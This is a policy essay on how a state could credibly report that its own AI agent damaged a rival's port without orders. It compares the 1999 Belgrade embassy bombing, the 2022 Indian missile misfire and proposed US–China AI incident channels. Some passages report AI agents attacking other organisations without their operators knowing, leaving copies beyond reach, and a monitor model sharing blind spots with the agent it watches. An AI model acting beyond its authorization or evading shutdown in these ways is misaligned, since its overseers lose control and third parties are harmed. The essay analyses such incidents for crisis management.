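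Another of the paper's proposals would help more with that point. A government would have to notify a legislative committee of the intended targets and foreseeable side effects within 72 hours of authorizing certain autonomous cyber operations. A minister who later said that the agent had no orders to damage a port could support the claim with a dated notification held outside the cyber command. A rival might not trust those legislators, but more people would have to take part in a lie. The main obstacle is domestic law, under which at most one of the six oversight bodies the paper examined could receive such a notification today.

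Nayak and colleagues go further and propose treaty language, but their draft would weaken the existing rule. It makes a state responsible for harm that an autonomous system causes "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation". It also excuses the state if the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits and the system had scored high enough for human control. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how well the state understands the system, predicts it, can override it, has time to intervene and can audit it afterward. With the paper's preferred settings, the pass mark is:

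pass mark = 0.7 × p + 0.28

Here p is the probability that the most civilian-looking target is in fact civilian. The pass mark is 0.875 when p is 85% and 0.98 when p is 100%. None of the 11 real operations the paper scored reached either mark, and a hypothetical well-governed system scored 0.91, which reaches only the lower one. A state that attacked a civilian port would therefore almost never qualify for the excuse. However, the paper's weights are illustrative, and governments negotiating a treaty could choose weights that make the test easier to pass.

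The draft's wording is a problem wherever the pass mark is set. It would reduce a state's responsibility if the state's agent ignored narrow orders, which Article 7 does not do. States can also agree by treaty to replace the general rules between themselves, so a government that signed the draft might lose the protection of Article 7 when a rival's agent exceeded its limits. The drafters could avoid this by removing both the excuse and the reference to authorized parameters.

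## The Belgrade embassy bombing of 1999 and the stray Indian missile of 2022

An injured state may have a strong legal claim to apologies and compensation, but these may not convince it that the attack was unintended. Two well-documented cases show what rivals have asked for and how they reacted to what they received. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2022 an Indian missile landed in Pakistan. Neither case involved AI, but in both a government told a rival that its own forces had not meant to do it. In that respect, they are closer to the invented port attack than the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are.

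The Indian case is the better parallel to an AI agent that acts without authorization, because nobody had ordered a launch. The Belgrade bombing is more like an agent following a mistaken instruction, since the American aircrew followed their orders exactly but the orders gave the wrong location.

### Five bombs on the wrong building

In the spring of 1999, NATO was bombing Yugoslavia to stop its government's repression in Kosovo. China opposed the campaign and had voted for a failed UN resolution to halt it. Around midnight on May 7, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which its crew believed was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 people.

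The United States admitted the mistake within a day. In *U.S. Deeply Regrets Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, Defense Secretary Cohen and CIA Director Tenet (1999) blamed faulty information about the target. They also called the campaign's precision "unparalleled in military history", described the bombing as an anomaly that was unlikely to happen again, and announced that NATO would intensify its air strikes. A Chinese official might have wondered how such a precise campaign had hit an embassy by mistake, and how anyone could be confident so soon that it wouldn't happen again.

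President Clinton apologized in public and wrote to China's president, Jiang Zemin, but could not reach him by phone, even though the two had agreed to set up a hotline less than two years earlier. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999) that the line went unused because China did not respond when Clinton asked to talk. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, write instead that calls on the hotline went unanswered. Whether or not the White House dialed, the obstacle was political. Jiang spoke to the Russian president over the Moscow–Beijing hotline that Monday but did not speak to Clinton until May 14.

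Meanwhile, crowds threw rocks at the US embassy in Beijing, where the ambassador was stuck for several days, and protesters burned the home of the American consul-general in Chengdu. Chinese state media did not report the American apologies until May 11. In testimony reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing* (1999), Stanley Roth, a senior State Department official, complained to Congress of an "inexplicable delay" before Jiang took Clinton's call. Fortune (2023), reporting on a later crisis over a Chinese balloon, said Chinese leaders suspect that Americans use hotlines to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. Jiang may have delayed because he thought taking the call would look like letting Clinton off.

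On May 10, China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, demanded a public apology, a thorough investigation, prompt disclosure of the detailed results, and severe punishment of those responsible. China also postponed high-level military contacts and suspended talks on arms control and human rights.

### The explanation taken to Beijing

In mid-June, Clinton sent Thomas Pickering, an under secretary of state, to Beijing with officials from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. They brought maps and satellite photographs and offered to answer questions. In *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*, Pickering attributed the bombing to three failures.

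The first was in finding the target. The CIA had the supply agency's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the bombs needed coordinates, and none of the three maps it consulted showed the agency. An intelligence officer took known addresses on parallel streets about a mile away and assumed that the buildings on Bulevar Umetnosti followed the same numbering. They didn't, so the officer picked a building about 300 meters from the real headquarters. Soldiers use this technique to find their way on the ground, but Pickering called it totally inappropriate for aiming bombs.

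The databases that should have revealed the error still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. American diplomats had visited the new building, and its address was in the phone book, but nobody had updated the no-strike list.

Finally, the officers who reviewed the target considered its military value and the risk to nearby buildings, but never asked whether it was the right building. One intelligence officer suspected that the building wasn't the supply agency, but because of missed phone calls and poor follow-up, senior officers had not heard about this doubt when the bombs fell.

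China rejected the explanation. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000), the ministry gives five reasons:

- The United States must have known where the embassy was.
- It knew the layout of foreign missions in Belgrade.
- Using a ground navigation method to plan an air strike was not logical.
- It updated its target databases often and kept targets separate from protected sites.
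- It was inconceivable that its reviews had missed the mistake.

All five rely on the assumption that the United States was too competent to make these errors. The last is the most persuasive, but its strength depends on whether the checks were independent. If three independent checks each miss a wrong target one time in ten, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But when checks rely on the same database, one bad entry can make them all fail. Pickering acknowledged that the American databases had copied the same outdated address and that part of the review was circular. This was a good answer to China's objection, but to give it, the United States had to admit how badly it kept its records.

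Pickering also tried to rule out a plot by rogue officials. He argued that the errors came from three separate areas and that some dated back to 1997, when nobody could have foreseen the war. That is a good argument against a plotter having arranged all three errors, but one who knew that the protected list was out of date would only have needed to submit the wrong coordinates and keep quiet. Dumbaugh (2000), in *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*, notes that this was the only target the CIA selected in the 78-day campaign, which would have fed such suspicions. Pickering said that investigators had found no evidence of a conspiracy.

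Arguments about motive did not settle whether the bombing was deliberate either. Pickering pointed out that Washington needed China's help at the UN to end the war, so bombing the Chinese embassy made no sense. But Chinese state newspapers had already claimed that the Americans wanted to punish China for opposing the campaign.

The White House's *Telcon with British Prime Minister Blair* (1999), a transcript that the US government later declassified, is consistent with the bombing having been an accident. The day after the bombing, Tony Blair told Clinton, "I am afraid these things happen," and Clinton replied that he had said the same. China had no access to this conversation in 1999, and the transcript would have shown only what the two leaders believed, not whether somebody at the CIA had planned the strike.

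### Discipline and payment

Eleven months after the bombing, the CIA fired one employee and disciplined six others. According to Swan's *CIA-Embassy* (2000), the six received penalties such as warnings and letters of reprimand, which barred them from raises or promotions for a year. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted eight sanctioned officers, including the one fired, and replied that it was "hard for people to believe" that so many people had neglected their duties at once (*Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results*, 2000).

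China had asked for severe punishment, but the United States imposed penalties suited to carelessness. These could satisfy only a government that already accepted carelessness as the cause. Anyone who thought the attack was deliberate would have seen a letter of reprimand as protection for the culprits.

The two governments agreed more easily on money. In July 1999, the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. It called this a "voluntary humanitarian payment" to avoid admitting legal liability. In December, it agreed to seek another $28 million from Congress for the embassy, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings.

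Dumbaugh reports that the property agreement presumed China would make no further demands for explanation, apology or punishment. Within four months, China again demanded that the United States punish those responsible. In May 2022, a Chinese spokesperson was still referring to NATO's "barbaric atrocities", according to BOL News' *China will never forget NATO’s bombing of Chinese embassy* (2022).

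### The missile that landed in Pakistan

At around 7 p.m. on March 9, 2022, the Indian Air Force launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile during what India later called routine maintenance. The missile spent seven minutes in Pakistani airspace, according to Eurasia Review's *Under The Shadow Of BrahMos*, and came down near the city of Mian Channu. It damaged some homes but hurt nobody. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) describes this as the first time that one nuclear-armed state's cruise missile had landed in another nuclear-armed state's territory.

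Pakistan's military made the incident public the next day. India acknowledged it only on March 11, in a three-paragraph statement reported in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). India blamed "a technical malfunction", called the incident deeply regrettable and announced an inquiry. It could have said the launch was a mistake before it knew the cause, though it may have wanted to establish the facts first. APLN's *An Accidental Missile Launch and a Lesson for Indian Communications* quotes a retired Indian air vice marshal who thought the head of the air force would have known within five minutes.

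India probably did not use the hotline between the two armies' operations chiefs. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) attributes this to people familiar with the matter, and Pakistani officials said that India had given them no information through any channel. An unnamed Indian source claimed that India had told Pakistan before its public briefing. But *The Missile Incident and Indian Misinformation*, from the Pakistani think tank CASS, points out that no official Indian statement mentions such a warning. A 1991 agreement also required each country to investigate an accidental airspace violation promptly and inform the other's air force of the results without delay.

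Bloomberg's sources also said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India, but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong. The Indian Air Force, meanwhile, was shutting down its missile systems to prevent another launch. It could have told Pakistan about the shutdown that evening without revealing anything about how the systems worked.

India's government later argued in the Delhi High Court that the misfire could have led to war, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. The government was defending its dismissal of an officer, so it had an interest in making the incident sound serious.

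### Pakistan's seven questions

On March 12, Pakistan published a list of questions in Pakistan's Press Information Department's *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022). It wanted to know:

1. what safeguards India had against accidental launches, and what had happened this time
2. what type of missile it was
3. what path it had flown and how it had turned into Pakistan
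4. whether it could destroy itself, and why it hadn't
5. whether India kept missiles ready to launch during maintenance
6. why India had not told Pakistan immediately
7. whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling it

These questions were well chosen because Pakistan could check some of the answers. It had tracked the flight and had the wreckage, so a false answer about the missile's path or type would have been risky. If India had answered those questions truthfully, Pakistan would have had a little more reason to trust India's answers about safeguards and rogue elements, which it could not check. Pakistan also demanded a joint inquiry, arguing that an internal one was not enough because the missile had landed on its territory.

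India gave very few answers. On March 15, Defense Minister Rajnath Singh told parliament that a missile had been "accidentally released" during maintenance and inspection and that the government was reviewing its procedures (Rediff, 2022). He did not name the missile, the launch site or the service involved. Pakistan's foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, called the launch highly irresponsible and India's answer "equally irresponsible", according to The Pioneer's *Pakistan rejects India's response to accidental missile launch, demands joint probe*.

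In August, the Indian Air Force announced that its inquiry had found three officers primarily responsible and that the government had dismissed them. Janes contrasts this finding with the original claim of a technical fault. Pakistan rejected the outcome the next day. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs accused India of hiding systemic failures behind "individual human error" and again demanded a joint inquiry (*Pakistan rejects India’s purported closure of the incident*, 2022).

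A fuller explanation emerged two years after the launch, only because one of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, went to court. According to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*, the air force told the Delhi High Court that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached to a junction box when their convoy was due to move. It said it had avoided a court martial partly because other countries wanted to know the practical details, and had avoided the usual dismissal procedure because that would have made secret matters public. India had therefore deliberately avoided the procedure that might have tested its explanation.

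### What the rivals demanded and received

The table compares what China and Pakistan demanded in their official statements with what they received.

| Reassurance | China after Belgrade | Pakistan after the missile |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt admission | Received within a day | Received after two days, once Pakistan had gone public; Pakistan demanded a reason for the delay |
| Apology | Demanded; the president and other officials apologized | Not among its demands; India expressed regret |
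| Detailed explanation | Demanded; a delegation gave one within six weeks | Demanded; India left most questions unanswered |
| Outside access | Demanded a thorough American investigation; could question the delegation | Demanded a joint inquiry; India never agreed |
| Punishment | Demanded; one person fired and at least six disciplined after 11 months | Not among its demands; three officers dismissed after five months |
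| Payment | Demanded; $4.5 million for people and $28 million for property | Not among its demands; none announced |
| Changes to prevent a repeat | Not among its four initial demands; updated databases and a duty to report embassy moves | Demanded an account of safeguards; India promised a review |

Both governments first blamed a faulty object and only later the people who used it. Cohen cited outdated maps three days after the bombing, but by June Pickering was stressing the officer's method and admitting that early American statements had been "confused and contradictory". India first blamed a technical malfunction, then three officers who had not followed procedures. These changes don't show that either government lied, since investigators often find the faulty object before they find out who misused it. A government that says "our AI agent did it" would also be starting with the object,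 and its rival should expect a later account about the people who gave the agent its access.

### Calming a crisis and being believed

The United States gave China much more than India gave Pakistan, but seems to have been believed less. In 2000, China's position was that the US explanation was not credible. Pakistan was suspicious enough to ask about rogue elements, but it mostly accused India of incompetence, recklessness and poor safeguards. This suggests that Pakistan probably wasn't sure it had been attacked.

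The most likely reason is the evidence each victim already had. Pakistan had seen a single missile that hit no military target. Bloomberg's sources said the missile had failed to arm itself, while *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) calls it unarmed. Either way, it would have been a very strange attack. In Belgrade, all five bombs hit the building the crew had aimed at. That accuracy ruled out a faulty bomb, but it was equally likely whether the Americans had the wrong address or had deliberately chosen the embassy, so the likelihood ratio for that evidence was about 1. To choose between the two explanations, China needed to know what American officials had known, and the Americans controlled nearly all of that evidence.

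Whatever they said in public, however, some Chinese leaders may have privately accepted that the bombing was a mistake. Their newspapers had called it deliberate within days, and the Los Angeles Times columnist Jim Mann believed Jiang had encouraged the demonstrations. Accepting Pickering's explanation a month later would have meant telling an angry public that it had been misled. Pakistan's leaders had not committed themselves in the same way.

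Both crises eased without an agreed explanation. In Pakistan, the most dangerous period was the first few hours, when India had said nothing. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Pakistan held back from a strike because of its own assessment, and no second missile arrived to change that assessment. India shut down its missile systems, which made a second launch less likely, but this can't have reassured Pakistan, which did not know about it.

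After the Belgrade bombing, the immediate danger was to American diplomats and to relations between the United States and China. Jiang finally took Clinton's call, a sign that tension was easing, and the payments later settled a practical dispute. By June 2000, both governments said relations had improved, according to the encyclopedia article *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade*. China had still not accepted the American explanation.

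An injured government can therefore ask first for things that help whether or not the other side is telling the truth. For example, if India had told Pakistan that it was shutting down its launchers, Pakistan could have watched for signs of another launch while staying suspicious of the first. Pakistan's question about rogue elements also mattered, but any answer would have been of little use on the first night.

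### If the missile had been an AI agent

The Indian missile could do no more damage after it landed, so Pakistan could wait, watch its radar and become more confident with each hour that passed without another launch. A port that has just lost its customs records to an AI agent can't take the same reassurance from a quiet period, because the agent may be dormant or running elsewhere. Waiting probably helped prevent a strike in 2022, but here it could give the agent time to do more damage.

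Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines an American autonomous system malfunctioning in the South China Sea, and the US military wanting to tell the Chinese military that the system's behavior is unintended. The Chinese commander would also need to know what the system might do next and how to stop it. In the port case, the rival could supply the addresses the agent used, the accounts it created and the names of its files. The port could search its network for these even if it thought the minister was lying. It would have to allow for the list being incomplete, and the rival would have to reveal some secrets to provide it.

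The physical evidence in the two older cases was also harder to alter. India could not change Pakistan's radar records or recover the wreckage. China could send someone to Bulevar Umetnosti to read the numbers on the buildings, and buy the commercial maps that Pickering mentioned. In the port case, the rival or the agent itself could have edited the agent's instructions and activity log.

A state using an AI agent could also easily repeat the American mistake of relying on checks that were not really independent. A cyber command might use one model to choose targets, another copy to monitor the operation and a third to review the activity log. If all three shared a blind spot, their agreement would be very weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. A rival would then have good reason to discount the command's report that three reviews had found no problem, even if the report was honest.

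Both older cases also had human witnesses with a grievance. According to the Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*, one of the disciplined CIA officers sued, claiming that the agency could have avoided the bombing if the officer's boss had consulted people who knew Belgrade. In India, Sharma accused two other officers of ignoring safety warnings on the launcher's screen, which the air force denied. Both had reasons to embarrass their governments, but in these reported claims they accused colleagues or superiors of carelessness, and neither said that anyone had ordered an attack on China or Pakistan.

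This is only modest evidence that both incidents were accidents, because junior officers might not know about a secret order and secrecy laws could prevent them from revealing one. But it came from people whose interests conflicted with their governments', unlike the accounts from Pickering's delegation and India's internal inquiry. The port's government should therefore ask who launched the agent, who was supervising it and what has happened to them since.

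## Agreements to report unauthorized incidents, from 1971 to the US–China AI channel

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Their agreement is the closest precedent for a duty to report a runaway AI agent, because it covers acts by a state's own forces that the state did not order. In 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published very little about how it will work.

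### The 1971 nuclear agreement

American and Soviet negotiators drafted the agreement alongside the SALT talks on limiting nuclear arms. The introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) describes a shared worry about accidental war, which a malfunction, a misread incident or an unauthorized act could start. The agreement took effect on the day of signing and has no expiry date. Its main duties are:

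- **Article 1:** Each side must maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use, and improve them "as it deems necessary".
- **Article 2:** Both must give immediate notice of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon it is must try to disable or destroy it before it does damage.
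- **Article 3:** Both must give notice if their missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, when this could lead to nuclear war.
- **Article 4:** Each must announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory toward the other.
- **Article 5:** In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each must act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely. Each may also send or request information.

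For AI agents, the most useful word in the agreement is "unexplained", because it means a government has to send notice before it knows whether anyone ordered the act. If the duty covered only unauthorized incidents, an honest official would want to finish an investigation before notifying a rival whose port had been damaged, and the rival can't wait that long.

The agreement has no system of verification and gives neither side a right to inspect the other's weapons, see its launch orders or question its officers. Each side judges its own safeguards. Article 5 allows a government to ask for information but does not require the other to answer. If Moscow had reported that a missile crew acted without orders, Washington would have had to rely on Moscow's word. The notice could still have been useful, because Washington could have watched for a second missile and checked whether Moscow destroyed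 the first, whether or not it believed the explanation.

The State Department's account does not mention either side ever sending a notice about an accidental or unauthorized incident. Either government could have sent one in secret, but there is no public example to show whether the other side would have believed it.

The two governments signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) to reduce the risk of war from "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident". The American center later ran similar links with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to support two arms control treaties. Staff who use a line for regular treaty business between emergencies are more likely to notice if it stops working.

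The nuclear duties would be harder to carry out with an AI agent. A government can count its warheads, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not know at first that their agents had attacked anyone. A duty to report an incident "immediately" can start only when somebody notices it. The duty to destroy the weapon is also harder to meet with an agent than with a missile, because the agent may have left copies on computers that its operator doesn't control.

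### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Official US–China talks on AI lapsed after one round in May 2024. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a new dialogue. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed the agreement on May 19, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but did not mention a system for reporting incidents.

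After meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 20 that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Chinese state media mentioned only discussion of issues "relating to AI" (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). The United States kept export controls on AI chips out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). This made it harder for either government to use the alert system as leverage in a trade dispute.

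The agreement came at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and China's State Council used the same wording but wrote "AI". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Both governments publicly committed to creating a channel, but neither announced that one was open. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what the notices would contain.

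A week later, Bessent told Axios that he still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. The likeliest explanation is that the governments had agreed to have a channel but had not settled its procedures. According to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), Bessent said that the September talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents, as well as terrorists and other non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. He also mentioned a case in which the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, and said the incident had helped convince Beijing of the technology's power.

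Bessent gave the fullest description of the channel so far on November 10, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) describes a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents, alongside talks on how to assess advanced models before release and keep humans in charge of them. Bessent said "our interests will not always coincide," according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), and the plan does not commit either country to slow down AI development.

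Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account does not mention the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but Xinhua's account does not include this agreement. Trump opposed global AI rules on the same trip, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

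Shenzhen therefore produced general support for talking about AI safety but no published progress on the channel. The two governments had scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for November. A news search found no report that it took place, though officials may have met without announcing it.

### What the two governments have not settled in public

The two governments have not published a threshold for using the channel. "Serious incidents" could mean anything from a blackout to an agent reading a few files in a ministry. If the threshold is too high, the governments will have no practice using the channel before the first real emergency, but if it is too low, each will have to decide whether to admit to ordinary spying.

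Nobody has announced who will staff the US–China AI channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not explain what happens after an alert, so it is unknown whether the receiving government must reply or whether the sender must answer follow-up questions. Bessent and He, who have led the talks, are economic officials, and neither would normally take an urgent call about a cyber command's agent. Staffing matters even between parties on good terms, as Australia found when OpenAI reported the Medicare intrusion to a department's generic email address.

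It is also unclear whose incidents the channel covers. Bessent described warnings from each country about its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). But a model's developer and its operator may be in different countries. Anthropic believed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run the 2025 espionage campaign with Claude, an American model. If the developer's country had the duty to warn, Washington would have to warn Beijing about an operation that it thought Beijing had ordered. Only the operator's government can say what an agent's orders were, so a useful agreement would require that government to send the notice.

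The US–China AI channel may not cover armed forces. In September, the two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If a military AI agent damaged a port, the officials on each line could treat the incident as the other line's responsibility.

### The design from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

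The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has published more detailed designs than either government. In provisional recommendations written after the May summit, Karson and Koh propose a dedicated US–China line for urgent AI incidents. They define an incident as a discrete event in which a malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behavior of an AI system endangers life or property badly enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. The attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal would probably not have met this definition, though the loss of a port's customs system might.

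They argue that existing lines are too slow and that the people on them lack the expertise. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Their design has these main features:

- **Voluntary.** Neither government makes an enforceable commitment, so neither gives up much by joining.
- **Civilian.** The State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. The Foreign Ministry could run the Chinese end with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Karson and Koh think military lines are more likely to close in a political dispute.
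- **Technical.** Officials exchange facts about an incident and do not use the line for intelligence or arguments over AI policy.
- **In regular use.** Staff exchange routine messages between emergencies.

The nuclear centers are one model for an AI center. A State Department official directs the American nuclear center, with a senior military officer as deputy. Karson and Koh suggest a similar arrangement, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from the AI standards center. They also suggest that a common form draw on existing schemes for classifying AI incidents, including one from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries.

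Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends a standing forum modeled mainly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. The forum would agree on definitions, share information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterward. It would include civilian and military cybersecurity representatives, so a cyber command could help write the rules for its own agents.

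| | 1971 agreement | US–China channel | Karson and Koh's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to send notice | A possible detonation or a warning-system alarm that risks nuclear war | "Serious incidents", with no published definition | Urgent, large-scale danger to life or property |
| Duty to notify | Yes, immediately | Unknown | None |
| Duty to answer questions | None | Unknown | None |
| Duty to stop the danger | The weapon's owner must try | Unknown | None |
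| Who runs it | Mainly the leaders' hotline | Unknown | Civilian agencies |
| Means of verification | None | Unknown | None |

A voluntary reporting system is easier to agree on than a 1971-style duty to report, but it makes silence harder to interpret. A government that knew about a runaway agent and kept quiet would not have broken any commitment, whereas under a duty to report it would have broken a promise that its rival could hold against it later. The United States and China trust each other so little that they may have to start with a voluntary system.

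### Where an unauthorized-action claim would fall

Karson and Koh want the line to deal with risks that both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by criminals and unintended effects across borders. They would leave out disputes over attribution and send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" through other channels. One reason may be that calls on the older lines, by their account, went unanswered after the Belgrade bombing in 1999 and again in 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan Island. If officials used the AI line to accuse each other of attacks, the accused government would have a reason to stop answering, and a call about a criminal group stealing a dangerous model might then go unanswered too.

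Governments still need a way to make accusations. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* records that President Obama used a direct line to Moscow in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the US election. Leaders can deliver such a warning themselves, without a technician at either end.

The port attack fits on both sides of Karson and Koh's boundary. The rival's cyber command broke into the customs system on purpose, which is adversarial, and the rival minister has admitted whose agent it was. But if the minister is telling the truth, the deletion was a loss of control with an unintended effect across a border, which is what the channel is for. Otherwise it was an attack and belongs elsewhere. The officials who receive the notice would have to know whether the claim was true before they could decide whether it belonged on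 the channel.

They could avoid this problem by adopting the 1971 agreement's approach to unexplained incidents. The rule might let a government send technical facts about any harmful AI agent action that it did not authorize or cannot yet explain. The receiving government would accept the facts without accepting the explanation, and would keep its right to demand compensation or raise the matter elsewhere. Its diplomats could then argue about attribution while its technicians used the line.

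This would also require someone on the line who knows about military AI agents. A State Department diplomat may not know about a Cyber Command operation, and could tell Beijing in good faith that the United States knew nothing about it. The nuclear centers' military deputy is probably a better model than a deputy from a civilian AI agency.

### A first notice for the port

Suppose that the rival state had reported the incident in writing before the port's foreign minister telephoned. It could have sent something like this (the details are invented):

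| Part of the notice | What the rival writes | What the port can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected systems | An AI agent deleted files in your customs system between 01:40 and 01:55 GMT. It also logged in to your cargo-booking system. | Disconnect both systems and protect any backups that survive |
| Identifying details | These are the network addresses it used, the three accounts it created, and the names and digital fingerprints of its files. | Search for them, block the addresses and close the accounts |
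| Actions taken to stop it | At 02:30 we canceled its credentials and shut down two of its three known servers. We have not yet reached the third. | Watch for traffic from the third server |
| What is unknown | We do not know whether it left copies in your network, or why it deleted the files. | Treat the list as incomplete and keep searching |
| Next report | We will write again at 08:00 GMT, even if we have nothing new. The duty officer's number is below. | Prepare questions, and notice if the report is late |

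The port's technicians can use all of this information without deciding whether the rival is honest. Similarly, when OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face in July to replace stolen credentials, the request made sense whether or not anyone had intended the attack.

In the notice, the rival lists what it has done to stop the agent but does not claim that the agent has stopped. An operator can be wrong about whether an agent has stopped, as OpenAI was in July when it first reported shutting down its research models. A government that declares the danger over and then has to correct itself will have trouble getting the other government to believe the rest of the notice.

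Statements about intent should go in a separate message. The rival might write: "Our records so far show no order to delete files. We have not yet interviewed the officers on duty." The port can test this later against records and witnesses. If the addresses came in the same message, the port's technicians might have to wait for them while its politicians argued over the excuse. The explanation is also more likely to change. Anthropic dropped its first account of its agents' behavior within about two months, but a list of the addresses they had used would have stayed just as useful.

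Even if the rival is not yet sure that the agent is its own, it can send the addresses and say that it is checking. That would help the port more than a confident statement about ownership a day later.

The port also needs protection. Its operators should confirm that the notice came from the rival's government, since AISI's test agent sent emails under invented names. They should accept only plain text and refuse any software the rival offers as a fix. A person should read the notice before any AI tool processes it, in case it contains hidden instructions.

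### False notices, secrets and unanswered calls

A state could use the channel to deceive. It might order an attack, promptly send an apologetic notice, and hope that its victim delays a response. It could also list real addresses that it no longer needs, so that defenders search for one agent while another keeps working. Karson and Koh do not discuss this. The best protection is to ensure that a notice never obliges the receiver to hold back its response or stop searching elsewhere. By sending a notice, the attacker would also admit that the agent was its own and give its victim details to check, and a false detail could expose the lie.

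A notice that arrives before the victim has found the damage may be fairly good evidence of an accident, because most attackers would rather stay hidden. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of honest states would send a notice that early, but only 3% of attackers would. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and a victim who started with a 5% chance of an accident should raise it to about 34%. If attackers began sending early notices 15% of the time, the ratio would fall to 2 and the chance would be only about 10%. The port could use the addresses in either case.

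Secrecy is a more serious obstacle for an honest government. A list of servers could expose other operations that use the same ones, and a description of how the agent got in could reveal a software flaw that the cyber command still wants to exploit. The command can reduce the first problem by giving each agent its own servers, so that a report exposes only those. It can also tell the port which machines to disconnect without explaining the flaw, though the port may then leave other machines open to the same attack. However it is worded, a report will still do the command some harm. If the port seemed likely to blame the damage on a broken disk, many commands would say nothing, as a voluntary system would allow.

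The receiving government may also refuse to answer for political reasons. Karson and Koh note that China left the Defense Telephone Link dormant during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan and the 2023 balloon crisis. They hope that civilian hosts and routine use will help, but concede that no US–China channel is immune to political shocks. They also argue that neither government is likely to demand concessions for keeping the line open if both feel equally at risk. The two governments may see the channel differently, however. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the earlier AI dialogue mostly as part of stabilizing the whole relationship, while the United States saw it as a way to manage specific risks. A government that values talks as a sign of good relations may suspend them to show that relations are bad.

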